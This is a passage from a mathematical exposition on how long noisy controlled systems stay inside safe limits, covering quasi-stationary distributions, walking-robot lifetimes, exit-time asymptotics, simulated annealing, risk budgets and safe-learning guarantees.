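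In the running example, runs that start at the two extremes, 5 and −5, have means of 0.625 and −0.625 after three steps and a standard deviation of 1.15, so well over half of the two distributions overlap. Starting from the overlap is almost as safe as starting from zero. The effect of the starting point therefore at least halves every three steps. Since the mean time to exit is 68,000 steps, the starting point stops mattering long before a typical run exits.

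Convergence is usually not uniform when the safe set is unbounded, because a run that starts very far away needs a long time to return. The 2018 criteria of Champagnat and Villemonais allow the speed of convergence to depend on the starting state. They cover systems of the form x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + w(t) with Gaussian noise and any safe set of positive size, if the pull towards the centre, |x| − |f(x)|, grows without limit as the state moves away. The machine that was unsafe only at speeds between 8 and 9 satisfies this condition, so its survival probability also decays exponentially. Some other processes, including certain branching processes, have several quasi-stationary distributions, so no single decay rate describes every starting distribution.

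### The system conditioned never to fail

An engineer might prefer to study only the runs that never fail. These have total probability zero when failure is certain, so we cannot select them directly. We can, however, select the runs that survive to a time T and then let T go to infinity. Over any fixed initial period, their behaviour approaches that of a new process, which mathematicians call the Q-process. Champagnat and Villemonais show that their two conditions guarantee that it exists. Its chance of moving from state x to state y in one step is the real system's chance multiplied by

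η(y) / (λ·η(x)),

which favours moves to states with good prospects of survival.

For the unfair coin, this factor changes the transition probabilities. After a head, the Q-process always gives tails, whereas the real coin has no memory and lands heads again 1% of the time. In the system x(t+1) = w(t), the function η is the same everywhere, and the Q-process draws each state from the truncated Gaussian, as if no disturbance were ever larger than 5. The Q-process therefore leaves out exactly the disturbances that make the real system fail, so it can't be used to estimate that system's safety.

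For Brownian motion between −a and a, conditioning on survival adds a force towards the centre that grows without bound near the edges. This force appears only because we have discarded every run that left the interval, and nothing in the real system produces it.

The Q-process's long-run distribution also differs from the quasi-stationary distribution. Brownian motion spends 82% of its time in the middle half of the interval under the Q-process, but at a late time only 71% of the surviving runs are there. The quasi-stationary distribution describes where survivors are now, including those about to leave, whereas the Q-process describes where they were well before the end of the period they survived. Champagnat and Villemonais (2018) prove in *Uniform convergence to the Q-process* that the time averages of runs that survive to time T approach the Q-process's distribution, with an error of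 order 1/T. An engineer who averaged the whole logs of surviving machines and took the result for their present condition would think the machines were further from their limits than they are.

Out of N runs, only about N·e^(−λ₀T) survive until time T. For Brownian motion between −5 and 5, collecting 1,000 runs that survive 1,000 units of time would take about 2 × 10²⁴ attempts.

### How long walking machines last

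In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) apply this theory to the walkers whose mean lifetimes they had reported a year earlier. They divide the possible states into a grid, add one fallen state that the walker never leaves, and compute the probability of moving between any two states in one footstep. The table of these probabilities has an eigenvalue of 1, which belongs to the fallen state. Its second-largest eigenvalue is the survival factor λ.

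For the rimless wheel on slopes with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the calculation uses a grid of 250 rolling speeds and 601 possible slopes for each footfall. The second eigenvalue is 0.999998446, which corresponds to the reported mean life of 643,600 steps. The third eigenvalue is about 0.5, so the remaining influence of the starting speed roughly halves at each step. Within a few steps, the wheel either has stopped or is rolling at a speed that barely depends on its starting speed. The mean life therefore varies by less than 1% across starting speeds.

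The wheel is certain to stop even though Byl and Tedrake truncate the slopes at 10 degrees from the average. By their formula for its speed, a wheel rolling at its steady speed stops if a single footfall lands on almost level ground, about 8 degrees below the average slope, and the truncation allows slopes down to −2 degrees. A faster wheel would need several bad footfalls in a row to stop, which also have positive probability. Truncating the noise at 4 degrees from the average instead of 10 would have created a robust invariant set, because by the same formula the wheel would roll forever if no slope were shallower than about 4 degrees.

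Byl and Tedrake also find that most failures happen from ordinary rolling speeds, without the wheel first slowing down over several steps. A low-speed alarm would therefore miss most failures. The computed lifetimes are approximate because placing each new speed on the grid adds a little artificial noise to the model.

The compass-gait walker, which has two rigid legs joined at a hip, lasts about 180,000 steps when the slope varies by half a degree. Its slopes average 4 degrees and stay between 0 and 8. Unlike the wheel, it is very sensitive to its starting state. On a constant slope, some starting states lead to steady walking and others to a fall within one to four steps. On rough ground, the starting states that give the full mean life form a region of nearly the same shape as the region that leads to steady walking on a constant slope. In the formula above, η is almost constant inside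 this rough-ground region and drops steeply at its edge.

They then add a motor at the hip and a push from the trailing foot, and search for the policy with the longest mean life. The terrain's height now changes randomly from one footfall to the next. When these changes have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the walker lasts about 76 steps under the best policy that uses only the terrain's statistics. It lasts about 12,000 if the policy also uses the height of the next footfall, which is a case of incomplete preview. With a standard deviation of half a centimetre, it lasts around 10,000 steps without the preview and more than a billion with it.

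### Why slightly less noise adds so much life

Halving the noise in the running example has an even larger effect. At 100 steps per second, reducing the standard deviation σ from 1 to 0.5 raises the uncontrolled system's mean time to leave ±5 from 11 minutes to about 67 million years.

To see why, consider what has to happen for the state to travel from 0 to 5. Each push w from the noise has a probability density proportional to e^(−w²/(2σ²)), so a series of independent pushes has a density proportional to

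e^(−(sum of the squared pushes)/(2σ²)).

When σ is small, the exit almost always follows the route with the smallest sum of squared pushes. A single push of 5 has a square of 25. Splitting it optimally over two steps lowers the sum to 20, and over three steps to 19.0. As the number of steps grows, the minimum approaches 18.75. On that limiting route, the state doubles at each step, passing through 0.625, 1.25 and 2.5 before reaching 5. Without noise, the system would return from 5 toward zero through the same values in reverse order.

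The mean exit time therefore grows roughly as e^(18.75/(2σ²)), or e^(9.375/σ²). The mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed this way of reasoning for continuous-time systems with small noise. Jung (2012), in *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes*, proves a discrete-time result for linear systems with Gaussian noise. As σ goes to zero, σ² times the logarithm of the mean exit time approaches a constant, which is 9.375 in the running example. For a linear system in any number of dimensions, with limits at ±L on one combination of the coordinates, the logarithm grows as

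L² / (2 × stationary variance of that combination).

The proof bounds the mean exit time from above and below. For the upper bound, it divides the run into blocks and uses the probability of the most likely exit route within a block. For the lower bound, it considers a run that starts at the origin. The variance in such a run never exceeds its stationary value, which limits how often the state can be beyond L.

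The constant 9.375 describes how the mean exit time changes with σ, not the time itself. At σ = 1, e^9.375 is about 12,000 steps, while the true mean is 68,000. When σ falls from 1 to 0.5, the exponent predicts a 1.6 trillion-fold increase, and the actual increase is about 3 trillion-fold.

Brownian motion gains only a factor of four from the same change because nothing pulls it back towards the centre, so it can reach the limit through many small pushes whose squares add up to almost nothing. The exponential gain comes from that pull. *Exit times for some nonlinear autoregressive processes* (Högnäs and Jung, 2019) extends the upper bound to systems whose pull is not proportional to the state. Suppose the limits are at ±1 and the state keeps 95% of its value at each step. The smallest sum of squared pushes that reaches a limit is then 0.0975. If a controller also moves the state 0.19 closer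 to zero at each step, and resets it to zero if it was within 0.2, the smallest sum rises to 0.69. The exponent in the paper's bound on the mean life therefore becomes about seven times as large.

All these exponents assume Gaussian noise. In Jung's general theorem, the assumed noise distribution determines how unlikely each push is. Under a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially with the size of the disturbance rather than with its square, the most likely way out of ±5 is a single large push, and the logarithm of the mean life grows only as 1/σ. For the controller that cancels the old state, reducing σ from 1 to 0.5 under Laplace noise raises the mean life from 12 seconds to 3.9 hours.

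### Does a failure in millions of years matter?

Saglam and Byl motivate their methods by remarking that any driver will arguably have an accident eventually, given "millions of years if necessary". An engineer could reply that a failure that distant is irrelevant to a car that will be scrapped after fifteen years.

The reply is sound if the model is right. Under exponential decay, the probability of failing during a service life much shorter than the mean life is about the ratio of the two. A machine with a mean life of 67 million years therefore has about a 1 in 7 million chance of failing in ten years of service. Its zero probability of surviving forever is no reason to reject the design. But failures can happen early even when the mean life is long, so the number of machines matters. In a fleet of a million such machines, the probability that at least one fails within the ten years is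 about 14%.

But a mean life of 67 million years can only be calculated, and the weakest part of the calculation is the tail of the noise distribution. On the most likely path out of the safe set, the last disturbance is 3.75, or 7.5 standard deviations when σ = 0.5. Under the Gaussian model, a disturbance at least that large occurs about once in 5,000 years at 100 steps per second, so no test programme can check whether the predicted frequency is correct. The once-in-a-billion-steps fault from the earlier example would also cut this mean life to less than four months.

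Ordinary records can rule out some alternatives to Gaussian noise. Suppose the limits lie seven standard deviations from the centre and the controller cancels the old state. The mean survival time is 124 years with Gaussian noise, but 3.3 minutes with Laplace noise of the same standard deviation. A few minutes of measurements would distinguish the two, since Laplace noise exceeds four standard deviations about once in 290 steps and Gaussian noise about once in 16,000. A distribution that departs from the Gaussian only beyond six standard deviations is much harder to detect, because Gaussian noise would produce a value that large only once in 59 days on average.

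The objection that failure is too remote to matter is therefore strongest when something besides the fitted curve limits the tail, such as a physical bound on the disturbance, or when the machine has already run for about as long as its designers claim it will last. Without such support, a predicted lifetime of millions of years mainly reflects the assumption that extreme disturbances follow the same law as ordinary ones. An engineer who has only the fitted curve can reasonably conclude that ordinary noise will not be the main cause of failure, and should look for the rare events that the curve leaves out.

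### Learning the decay rate from experience

In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) use the leading eigenvalue and its function η to measure safety when the system's equations are unknown. They observe that the infinite-horizon safety probability is typically zero everywhere, so it cannot show which of two states is safer. The eigenvalue can still compare whole policies, and η can still compare states under one policy. They also define a version of η that scores each state-action pair, so that a robot can compare its available actions.

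The method learns both quantities from recorded transitions. A neural network represents the score, and a single adjustable number represents the eigenvalue. Training penalises the network whenever the score of the next state and action differs from the eigenvalue times the present score, with failed states scoring zero. A second penalty keeps the highest score near 1, since a score of zero everywhere would otherwise satisfy the first requirement. The procedure imitates power iteration, a standard way to find a leading eigenvalue by repeatedly applying an operator and rescaling the result.

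Jang and colleagues first run tests on four simulated reinforcement learning tasks, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error to earn rewards. A running robot has to keep its torso low, a hopping robot has to keep its torso high, a lander has to touch down gently and upright, and a four-legged robot has to carry a ball on a plate without dropping it. The ideal policy would earn as much reward as possible while keeping its eigenvalue above a target close to 1. The eigenvalue is hard to optimise directly because it depends on the whole policy, so they instead require that the expected next score be at least the target times the present score. They compare the resulting policies with SAC, an algorithm that ignores safety, and with RESPO and EFPPO, which account for it. Over four training runs per task, they report a better balance between reward and steps without failure than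 with any of the three.

The second test uses a real robot arm that picks up a bowl of almonds and pours them into a pan. Spilling almonds outside the pan or hitting something counts as a failure. The team recorded 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failed ones, and trained a policy to imitate them. At each step, the policy proposes 50 actions, the learned score ranks them, and the arm carries out the tenth best. In 20 trials per setting, this arm succeeded more often and failed less often than one that followed the policy without ranking. It also did better than an arm trained only on successful demonstrations. In one run without ranking, the score dropped when the gripper held the bowl poorly, before any almonds fell.

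Choosing the action with the highest score worked less well, because that action was often unlike anything in the demonstrations, and the score is unreliable for such actions. Jang and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with the need for examples of failure and a tendency to overestimate safety early in training. The need for failures is the more serious problem for machines meant to last a long time. A policy with an eigenvalue of 0.999 survives 1,000 steps 37% of the time, and one with 0.9999 does so 90% of the time, so a modest number of runs is enough to tell them apart. To distinguish a mean life of a million steps from one of ten million, the method would have to learn the eigenvalue to within about one part in a million, from data that contain hardly any failures.

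## Hazards that shrink over time

A system can last forever with positive probability if its hazards fall fast enough to have a finite sum. When the system's law stays fixed and the safe set is bounded, the hazard usually settles at a constant level. It keeps falling only if something else keeps changing, such as the noise fading, the state moving ever further from danger, or the controller improving.

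### Noise that fades

Take the controller that cancels the old state, so that x(t+1) = w(t), with safe limits at ±K. Let the noise be Gaussian with variance c/log t, where log is the natural logarithm and c is a constant. At step t the limit is then K·√(log t/c) standard deviations from the centre. The chance that a Gaussian value lies more than a standard deviations out is roughly e^(−a²/2), so

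h(t) ≈ e^(−K²·log t/(2c)) = t^(−K²/(2c)),

apart from a factor that falls only as 1/√(log t). The hazards have a finite sum if the exponent K²/(2c) is above 1 and an infinite sum if it is below 1. When it equals 1, the hazards fall as 1/(t·√(log t)), and these still add up to infinity. Permanent survival therefore has positive probability exactly when K² exceeds 2c.

For K = 5, the critical value of c is 12.5. The table compares constant noise with noise that fades at three different rates, all at 100 steps per second. Every system starts with a standard deviation of 1, so for fading noise we start the clock at t = e^c instead of t = 1.

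| Noise | Standard deviation after a year | Survives a day | Survives a year | Survives a billion years | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.7% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0 |
| c = 15 | 0.83 | 7% | less than 1 in a billion | practically 0 | 0 |
| c = 12.5 | 0.76 | 60% | 29% | 4% | 0 |
| c = 10 | 0.68 | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The noise in the last two rows differs by only about a tenth after a year, yet one system is certain to fail eventually and the other will probably last forever. With c = 10, most of the risk comes on the first day.

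The noise can fade very slowly, but it must never stop fading. With c = 10, the variance takes 56 days to halve and another 75 million years to halve again. If it levelled off after those 56 days, the hazard would stay at about 1.5 × 10⁻¹², and the system would certainly fail, after about 200 years on average. Physical noise usually does level off. Thermal noise, for example, fades only while the equipment keeps getting colder.

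If some of the old state remains at each step, the noise has to fade faster. In the running example without control, the variance of the state is 4/3 that of the noise, so K² has to exceed 8c/3, which means c has to be below 9.375. The same constant appeared in the previous section, where the mean exit time grew roughly as e^(9.375/σ²). The hazard is roughly the inverse of the mean exit time, so when σ² is c/log t, the hazard is roughly t^(−9.375/c). A system with c = 10 can therefore last forever if a controller cancels the old state, but not without control.

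Appleby, Cheng and Rodkina (2013), in *On the Classification of the Asymptotic Behaviour of Solutions*, study the same question in continuous time. In their model, a force always pulls the state towards zero while noise of strength σ(t) disturbs it. Whatever the strength of the force, the state almost surely settles at zero if σ²(t)·log t tends to zero, and almost surely makes ever larger excursions if σ²(t)·log t tends to infinity. If σ²(t)·log t tends to a positive number, the state keeps fluctuating, but it stays bounded provided that the force grows without limit as the state moves away from zero.

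For a force proportional to the state, the paper also gives the size of the late excursions. If the variance of the state times log t tends to L, the excursions keep coming close to √(2L) but eventually stay below any higher level. This matches the condition that K² must exceed 2c. A remark and an example in the paper use σ²(t) in place of the variance. In the paper's linear equation the variance is only about half of σ²(t), so both overstate the excursions by a factor of √2. *Classification of the Asymptotic Behaviour of Globally Stable Differential Equations* (2013) obtains similar conditions in several dimensions.

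### The same threshold in simulated annealing

Appleby and colleagues build on work by Chan and Williams, who were interested in simulated annealing, a method for finding the lowest point of a cost function that has many valleys. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992) review the method for a finite set of states in *Simulated Annealing*. At each step, the algorithm picks a random neighbour of the present state and moves there if the cost is no higher. If the cost is higher by d, it moves with probability e^(−d/T), where T is an artificial "temperature" that the user lowers over time. The uphill moves let the algorithm climb out of a valley that is not the deepest.

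Hajek's 1988 paper, *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, determines how slowly the temperature must fall. Let d* be the smallest climb that suffices to reach a lowest-cost state from every other state. With T(t) = c/log(1 + t), the probability that the algorithm is at a lowest-cost state tends to 1 if and only if c is at least d*. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis explain the result with the Borel–Cantelli lemma. A run stuck in a valley of depth d* has infinitely many chances to escape, each with probability about e^(−d*/T(t)), or (1 + t)^(−d*/c). The sum of these probabilities is infinite exactly when c is at least d*.

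Three states in a row illustrate this. State A has cost 1, state B has cost 3, and state C has cost 0, so a run at A must climb by 2 to reach C. With c = 1, it leaves A at step t with probability 1/(1 + t)². As in the earlier example with these hazards, a run that starts at A when t = 1 has probability 1/2 of never leaving. With c = 2, the probability of leaving at step t is 1/(1 + t), and the run almost surely leaves. Once it reaches C, it must climb by 3 to leave, which has probability (1 + t)^(−1.5). These probabilities have a finite sum, so the run leaves C only finitely often and eventually stays there.

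An annealing user wants the escape probabilities to have an infinite sum so that the run leaves A, whereas a control engineer wants a finite sum so that the state can stay in a safe valley. The engineer's requirement is also stricter. With c = 3 or more, the algorithm still succeeds in Hajek's sense because the probability of being at C tends to 1. But the probabilities of leaving C have an infinite sum, so every run leaves C infinitely often, at ever longer intervals, and would fail the engineer's requirement.

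The threshold does not depend on the details of the algorithm. *Mathematical aspects of the Digital Annealer's simulated annealing algorithm* (2023) proves the same necessary and sufficient condition for a variant of the method. *Convergence of the kinetic annealing for general potentials* (2021) studies a version in which the state also has a velocity, and finds that under fast cooling the state can stay stuck with positive probability. Recording the best state visited does not solve the problem, since a stuck run may never visit a better one.

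Users often multiply the temperature by a fixed factor at each step, which cools far faster than Hajek's theorem allows. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis report that the results are mixed, but sometimes better than those of the best specialised methods. They consider the long-run guarantees "largely irrelevant" in practice because the constants involved are extremely large.

### Drift away from danger

The hazard can also fall when the noise does not weaken. Suppose an insurer's reserves start at x and follow Brownian motion with upward drift μ, so their change over time t has mean μt and variance σ²t. The insurer is ruined if the reserves ever reach zero. The reserves have no upper limit, so the safe set is unbounded.

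To find the probability of ruin, consider the quantity e^(−a·X(t)), where X(t) is the level of the reserves. Over a time t, its expected value changes by the factor e^(−aμt + a²σ²t/2). With a = 2μ/σ² this factor is 1, so the expected value stays at its starting level, e^(−ax). Now stop the process when the reserves reach either zero or some high level b. If p is the probability that they reach zero first, then

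e^(−ax) = p·1 + (1 − p)·e^(−ab).

As b grows, the last term vanishes and p tends to e^(−ax). Therefore

probability of surviving forever = 1 − e^(−2μx/σ²).

With μ = 0.1, σ = 1 and x = 10, this is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. The runs that fail do so after 100 units of time on average, because runs that last much longer have usually drifted far from zero. For the early example with a drift of 1 per step and a start at 10, the formula gives a ruin probability of e^(−20), about 1 in 485 million. In discrete time this is an upper limit, since a failing run usually jumps past zero instead of landing on it.

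As in that example, the main claim fails only because the safe set is unbounded. Ruin is certain again if the reserves are capped, perhaps because the insurer pays out any surplus. With the same drift, noise and starting point, the mean time to ruin is about 2,260 units of time for a cap of 20 and about 950,000 for a cap of 50. For a company with a limited life, a high cap can therefore be nearly as safe as having no cap.

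The drift μ also has to be positive. If μ is zero, the formula gives zero probability of surviving forever, as in the earlier example of Brownian motion above a single limit. An estimate of μ from a record of length T has a standard error of σ/√T, so a drift of 0.1 is two standard errors above zero when the record is 400 units long, which is four times the average length of a failing run.

### Risk budgets

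A designer can turn summability into a requirement by giving every step its own maximum risk. A common choice is to allow a risk of at most

6δ/(π²t²)

at step t, where δ is the total risk that the designer will accept. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, these allowances add up to exactly δ. By Boole's inequality, a system that keeps to them has a probability of at most δ of ever failing. Unlike equal shares, this schedule therefore works over an infinite horizon. It spends 61% of the budget on the first step.

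The schedule sets how small the risk must be at each step, but it does not lower the risk. In the running example with limits at ±5, no controller can reduce the chance of exit below 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per step. With δ = 1%, the allowance drops below this level at step 103, about a second into the run at 100 steps per second. From then on, no controller can keep to the schedule. A different schedule would only change when this happens, because allowances with a finite sum eventually fall below any fixed positive number.

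A designer can meet a schedule if they have some way to keep lowering the risk. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) considers AI systems that modify themselves within set bounds, with a randomised check on each change. The verifier makes a check more reliable by repeating it N times and taking the majority answer, which is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). The paper notes that error allowances of δ/2, δ/4, δ/8, … keep the total error within δ over an endless sequence of checks. By its formula, each check then needs about 12 or 13 more repetitions than the one before. Under the 6δ/(π²t²) schedule, the number of repetitions grows only with log t. The paper adds that the error bound does not imply a uniform limit on the running time of an infinite run.

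Keeping to a risk budget can also mean giving up benefits. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself. The probabilities of accepting harmful changes should have a finite sum, while the number of good changes accepted should grow without limit. Scrivens proves that a classifier cannot achieve both if the scores of safe and unsafe changes overlap and its risk allowances fall as a power of the step number, as 6δ/(π²t²) does. As the classifier becomes stricter, it rejects so many good changes that the expected number it ever accepts is finite.

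For a fixed number of steps, it is easy to calculate how many safe changes a classifier can accept. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow Gaussian curves with standard deviation 1, and safe changes score 2 higher on average. If a total risk allowance of 0.1 is split equally over 1,000 steps, the best classifier accepts 4.3% of the safe changes, or about 43 if each step offers one. If the same allowance is split over a million steps, it accepts about 690, which is only 16 times as many from a thousand times as many steps.

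The impossibility result has two exceptions. Allowances that fall more slowly, such as 1/(n·(log n)²) at step n, may permit both goals. A verifier that proves a change is safe, instead of estimating the probability, can also accept good changes indefinitely at no risk.

### Learning and the hazard floor

A controller that learns from data can reduce the part of the hazard that comes from error in its model of the system. Suppose an unknown constant offset is added to the system at every step, along with the standard Gaussian noise. The controller cancels the old state and subtracts its best estimate of the offset, which is the average of the t disturbances measured so far. The estimate has variance 1/t, so the next state has variance 1 + 1/t.

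| Measurements so far | Hazard with limits at ±5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| No limit | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

The hazard falls by a factor of about 200 in the first ten steps, then levels off at a floor set by the fresh noise. More data about the offset cannot lower this floor. Over the first day, uncertainty about the offset adds less than 0.001 to the sum of the hazards, while the floor adds about 5. With any constant floor above zero, the hazards sum to infinity and failure is certain, however well the controller learns. Data can lower the floor only by revealing that part of the apparent noise is predictable, as with the correlated noise discussed earlier.

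If the noise doesn't impose a minimum risk of leaving the safe set at every step, learning can be enough to keep the system safe. If the noise is uniform between −4 and 4, with the same limits and another unknown offset, the state can leave the safe set only if the estimate is wrong by more than 1. After t measurements, the probability of such an error is at most 2e^(−t/32) by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of bounded random quantities strays far from its mean. These probabilities have a finite sum over all steps. If the controller starts with 300 measurements from a test bench, the sum is less than 0.6%, so the system stays safe forever with a probability above 99.4%.

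Published guarantees for safe learning divide in the same way. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) guarantees safety for all time by using a controller that keeps the system in a robust invariant set. It assumes that every disturbance lies in a bounded set estimated from data, so the guarantee holds only as long as the real disturbances stay within that set.

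*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) also gives a safety guarantee for all time. At each step, its filter looks for a plan that reaches a known safe region within a fixed number of steps. If it cannot find a new plan, it follows the last one to the end and then switches to a controller that keeps the system in that region. The proof assumes that, with probability at least p, the model's error stays in given sets for all time, and concludes that the system stays safe with at least that probability. If the errors are independent Gaussians of constant strength and the sets are of limited size, the largest possible p is zero, so the theorem guarantees only that the probability of staying safe is at least zero.

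Uncertainty about fixed parameters is easier to cover for all time. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) builds confidence sets for the unknown parameters instead of splitting the accepted risk over the steps. It plans trajectories that are safe for every value in these sets, so all constraints hold at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. This works because the parameters, like the frozen offset, don't change. Fresh noise needs a separate bound.

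Papers that allow Gaussian noise give weaker safety guarantees or add a condition. Two of them concern the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in which a controller steers a linear system at the lowest quadratic cost. Because unbounded noise makes it impossible to guarantee safety with certainty, *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) allows a fixed probability of failure over a run of T steps, with limits that grow with the largest disturbance. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026) gives a stagewise guarantee that each constraint holds with probability at least 1 − δ at each of T steps.

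In *Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments*, Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021) guarantee that the state remains in the safe set under Gaussian noise of unknown mean and covariance, with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes, provided their optimisation problem has a feasible solution. If the guarantee is read as covering endless operation, that condition would have to fail at some point when the safe set is bounded and the noise has constant strength, because no controller could keep the state inside forever with such a probability.

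### Falling hazards and human extinction

Economists and philosophers use the same sum to ask whether humanity can survive indefinitely. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines a hazard rate for a human-caused existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Long-term survival is possible only if the total hazard over all future time is finite. If the present rate is high, survival therefore requires that we live in a temporary "time of perils". Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model assumes a link between technology and risk, and they concede that it gives no reason to expect the rate to fall. In their second model, new technology always raises the risk directly, but a richer society gives up more consumption for safety. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people grow richer, the best policy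 makes the hazard rate rise at first and then fall fast enough for survival to be possible. This result depends on governments choosing something close to that policy. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that advocates have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he examines three arguments for it and finds none of them convincing.

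## Safe limits that widen over time

A system under noise of constant strength can also last forever if its safe limits keep widening. The hazard depends on the limit's size relative to the noise, so widening the limits works like reducing the noise. An envelope is a limit K(t) that grows with time, and the system fails at the first step t where |x(t)| exceeds K(t). How fast the envelope must widen depends mainly on whether the system corrects its errors or lets them add up.

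### Errors that the system corrects

The calculation for fading noise also applies to the running example when the controller cancels the old state. If the envelope is K(t) = √(2a·log t), where a is a constant, the hazard at time t is roughly t^(−a), and the sum of the hazards over time is finite only if a is above 1. The critical envelope is therefore √(2·log t). Without control, the critical envelope is s·√(2·log t), where s is the stationary standard deviation, about 1.155.

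The factor √(2·log t) grows very slowly, so the limits need to widen only modestly. It is 5.26 after a million steps (just under three hours at 100 steps per second) and 7.43 after a trillion (317 years). The system with fading noise and c = 10, which had a 96% chance of lasting forever, corresponds exactly to one with constant noise and limits that start at ±5 and widen to ±7.4 after a year and ±10.3 after a billion years.

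The same law holds in continuous time for stationary Gaussian processes whose correlations die out fast enough. Results in *An Erdös–Révész type law of the iterated logarithm for order statistics* (Debicki and Kosiński, 2016) imply that such a process, measured in standard deviations, almost surely exceeds √(2·log t) infinitely often but eventually stays below any larger multiple of √(log t).

This slow growth depends on the Gaussian tail. Under Laplace noise with standard deviation 1, the controlled state exceeds K with probability e^(−√2·K), so the critical envelope is (log t)/√2, which is 9.8 at a million steps and 19.5 at a trillion. If the chance of a disturbance larger than K falls only as 1/K³, the critical envelope grows as the cube root of t and is a hundred times larger at a trillion steps than at a million.

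### Errors that add up

Some systems never correct their errors. A vehicle that estimates its position by adding up its measured movements also adds up the measurement errors. If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the total error is a random walk, x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t), and its standard deviation after t steps is σ√t.

The law of the iterated logarithm, which Aleksandr Khinchin first stated in 1924, gives the critical envelope for a random walk:

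√(2σ²t·log log t).

The walk almost surely crosses this envelope only finitely often if we enlarge it by any fixed percentage, but infinitely often if we shrink it by any fixed percentage. The table compares the two kinds of system when the noise has standard deviation 1.

| System | Critical limit at a million steps | Critical limit at a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Running example without control | 6.1 | 8.6 |
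| Random walk | 2,290 | 2.58 million |

At a million steps, the walk's standard deviation is 1,000, so its critical limit is only 2.29 standard deviations from zero, and the walk has a 2% chance of being outside it at that step. The walk's position relative to the limit changes substantially only when the number of steps grows by some factor, such as two. A trillion steps contain only 40 doublings, so the walk has a few dozen separate chances to cross. If its positions at different steps were independent, it would have a trillion chances and would cross such a limit again and again.

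The proof divides time into blocks that end at r, r², r³ and so on. To show that the walk crosses an envelope 1 + ε times the critical one only finitely often, we choose r slightly above 1 and below (1 + ε)². The probability that the walk exceeds a given level during a block is at most about twice the probability that it exceeds that level at the block's last step. For the envelope, this bound is roughly k^(−(1+ε)²/r) in block k. Because r is below (1 + ε)², the sum over all blocks is finite, so by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma the walk crosses the envelope in only finitely many blocks.

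For an envelope 1 − ε times the critical one, we choose a large r. The walk's movements in different blocks are independent, and each accounts for nearly all of the walk's variance at the end of its block. The probability that the movement alone exceeds the envelope is roughly k^(−(1−ε)²/(1−1/r)). For large enough r, these probabilities have an infinite sum, so by the second lemma the movement exceeds the envelope in infinitely many blocks. The first half of the proof shows that the walk's position at the start of each such block is eventually too close to zero to cancel the movement.

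The law holds for any independent, identically distributed noise with mean zero and finite variance. Adding up many disturbances averages out the shape of their distribution, so Laplace noise has the same critical envelope here as Gaussian noise.

The two critical envelopes follow the same law, with time measured differently. If we divide Brownian motion by √t and measure time by u = log t, we get an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is pulled towards zero in proportion to its distance from zero. The running example is a discrete version of this process, as Grebenkov (2014) explains in *First Exit Times of Harmonically Trapped Particles*. Its critical envelope in standard deviations is √(2·log u), which is √(2·log log t) in the original time.

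### Limits that grow with the square root of time

A designer might set the limit at a fixed number c of standard deviations, which is c√t for a random walk with σ = 1. Dividing the walk by √t and measuring time as u = log t makes this limit constant, so failure is certain. The survival probability falls exponentially in u, and therefore as a power of t.

Olshen and Siegmund (1969) prove in *Some First Passage Problems for Sₙ/√n* that |x(t)| almost surely exceeds c√t at some step, however large c is. Their theorem covers sums of independent disturbances with mean 0 and variance 1, even if the distribution varies from step to step, provided that x(t)/√t does not tend to zero in probability. Under the same conditions, the conclusion can fail if there is a limit on only one side.

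*Random walks with square-root boundaries* (Denisov, Sakhanenko and colleagues, 2025) traces the study of such limits to Blackwell and Freedman, who found that for a walk with steps of ±1 the mean exit time is finite only if c is below 1. Breiman showed that the survival probability falls as t^(−γ), where γ depends on c but not on the distribution of the disturbances, as long as their third moment is finite. The exponents in the table come from the equation for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process between fixed limits.

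| Limit in standard deviations (c) | Exponent γ | Survival probability halves when t grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.012 | about 10²⁵ |

With c = 3, failure is certain but has little practical importance, because no machine will run for 10²⁵ times as long as it already has. With c = 2, failure matters in practice. Suppose an analyst compares two equally good versions of a website and checks the result after every visitor against the usual 95% threshold of 1.96 standard deviations. If the test continues indefinitely, the analyst will find a "significant" difference with probability one. The chance of avoiding this false alarm falls by about a quarter each time the number of visitors grows tenfold.

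A larger starting margin does not prevent failure. For a single limit, Denisov and colleagues prove that the survival probability is approximately a constant times t^(−p/2), where p depends only on c. The starting distance from the limit and any initial time offset change only the constant.

### Envelopes close to the critical one

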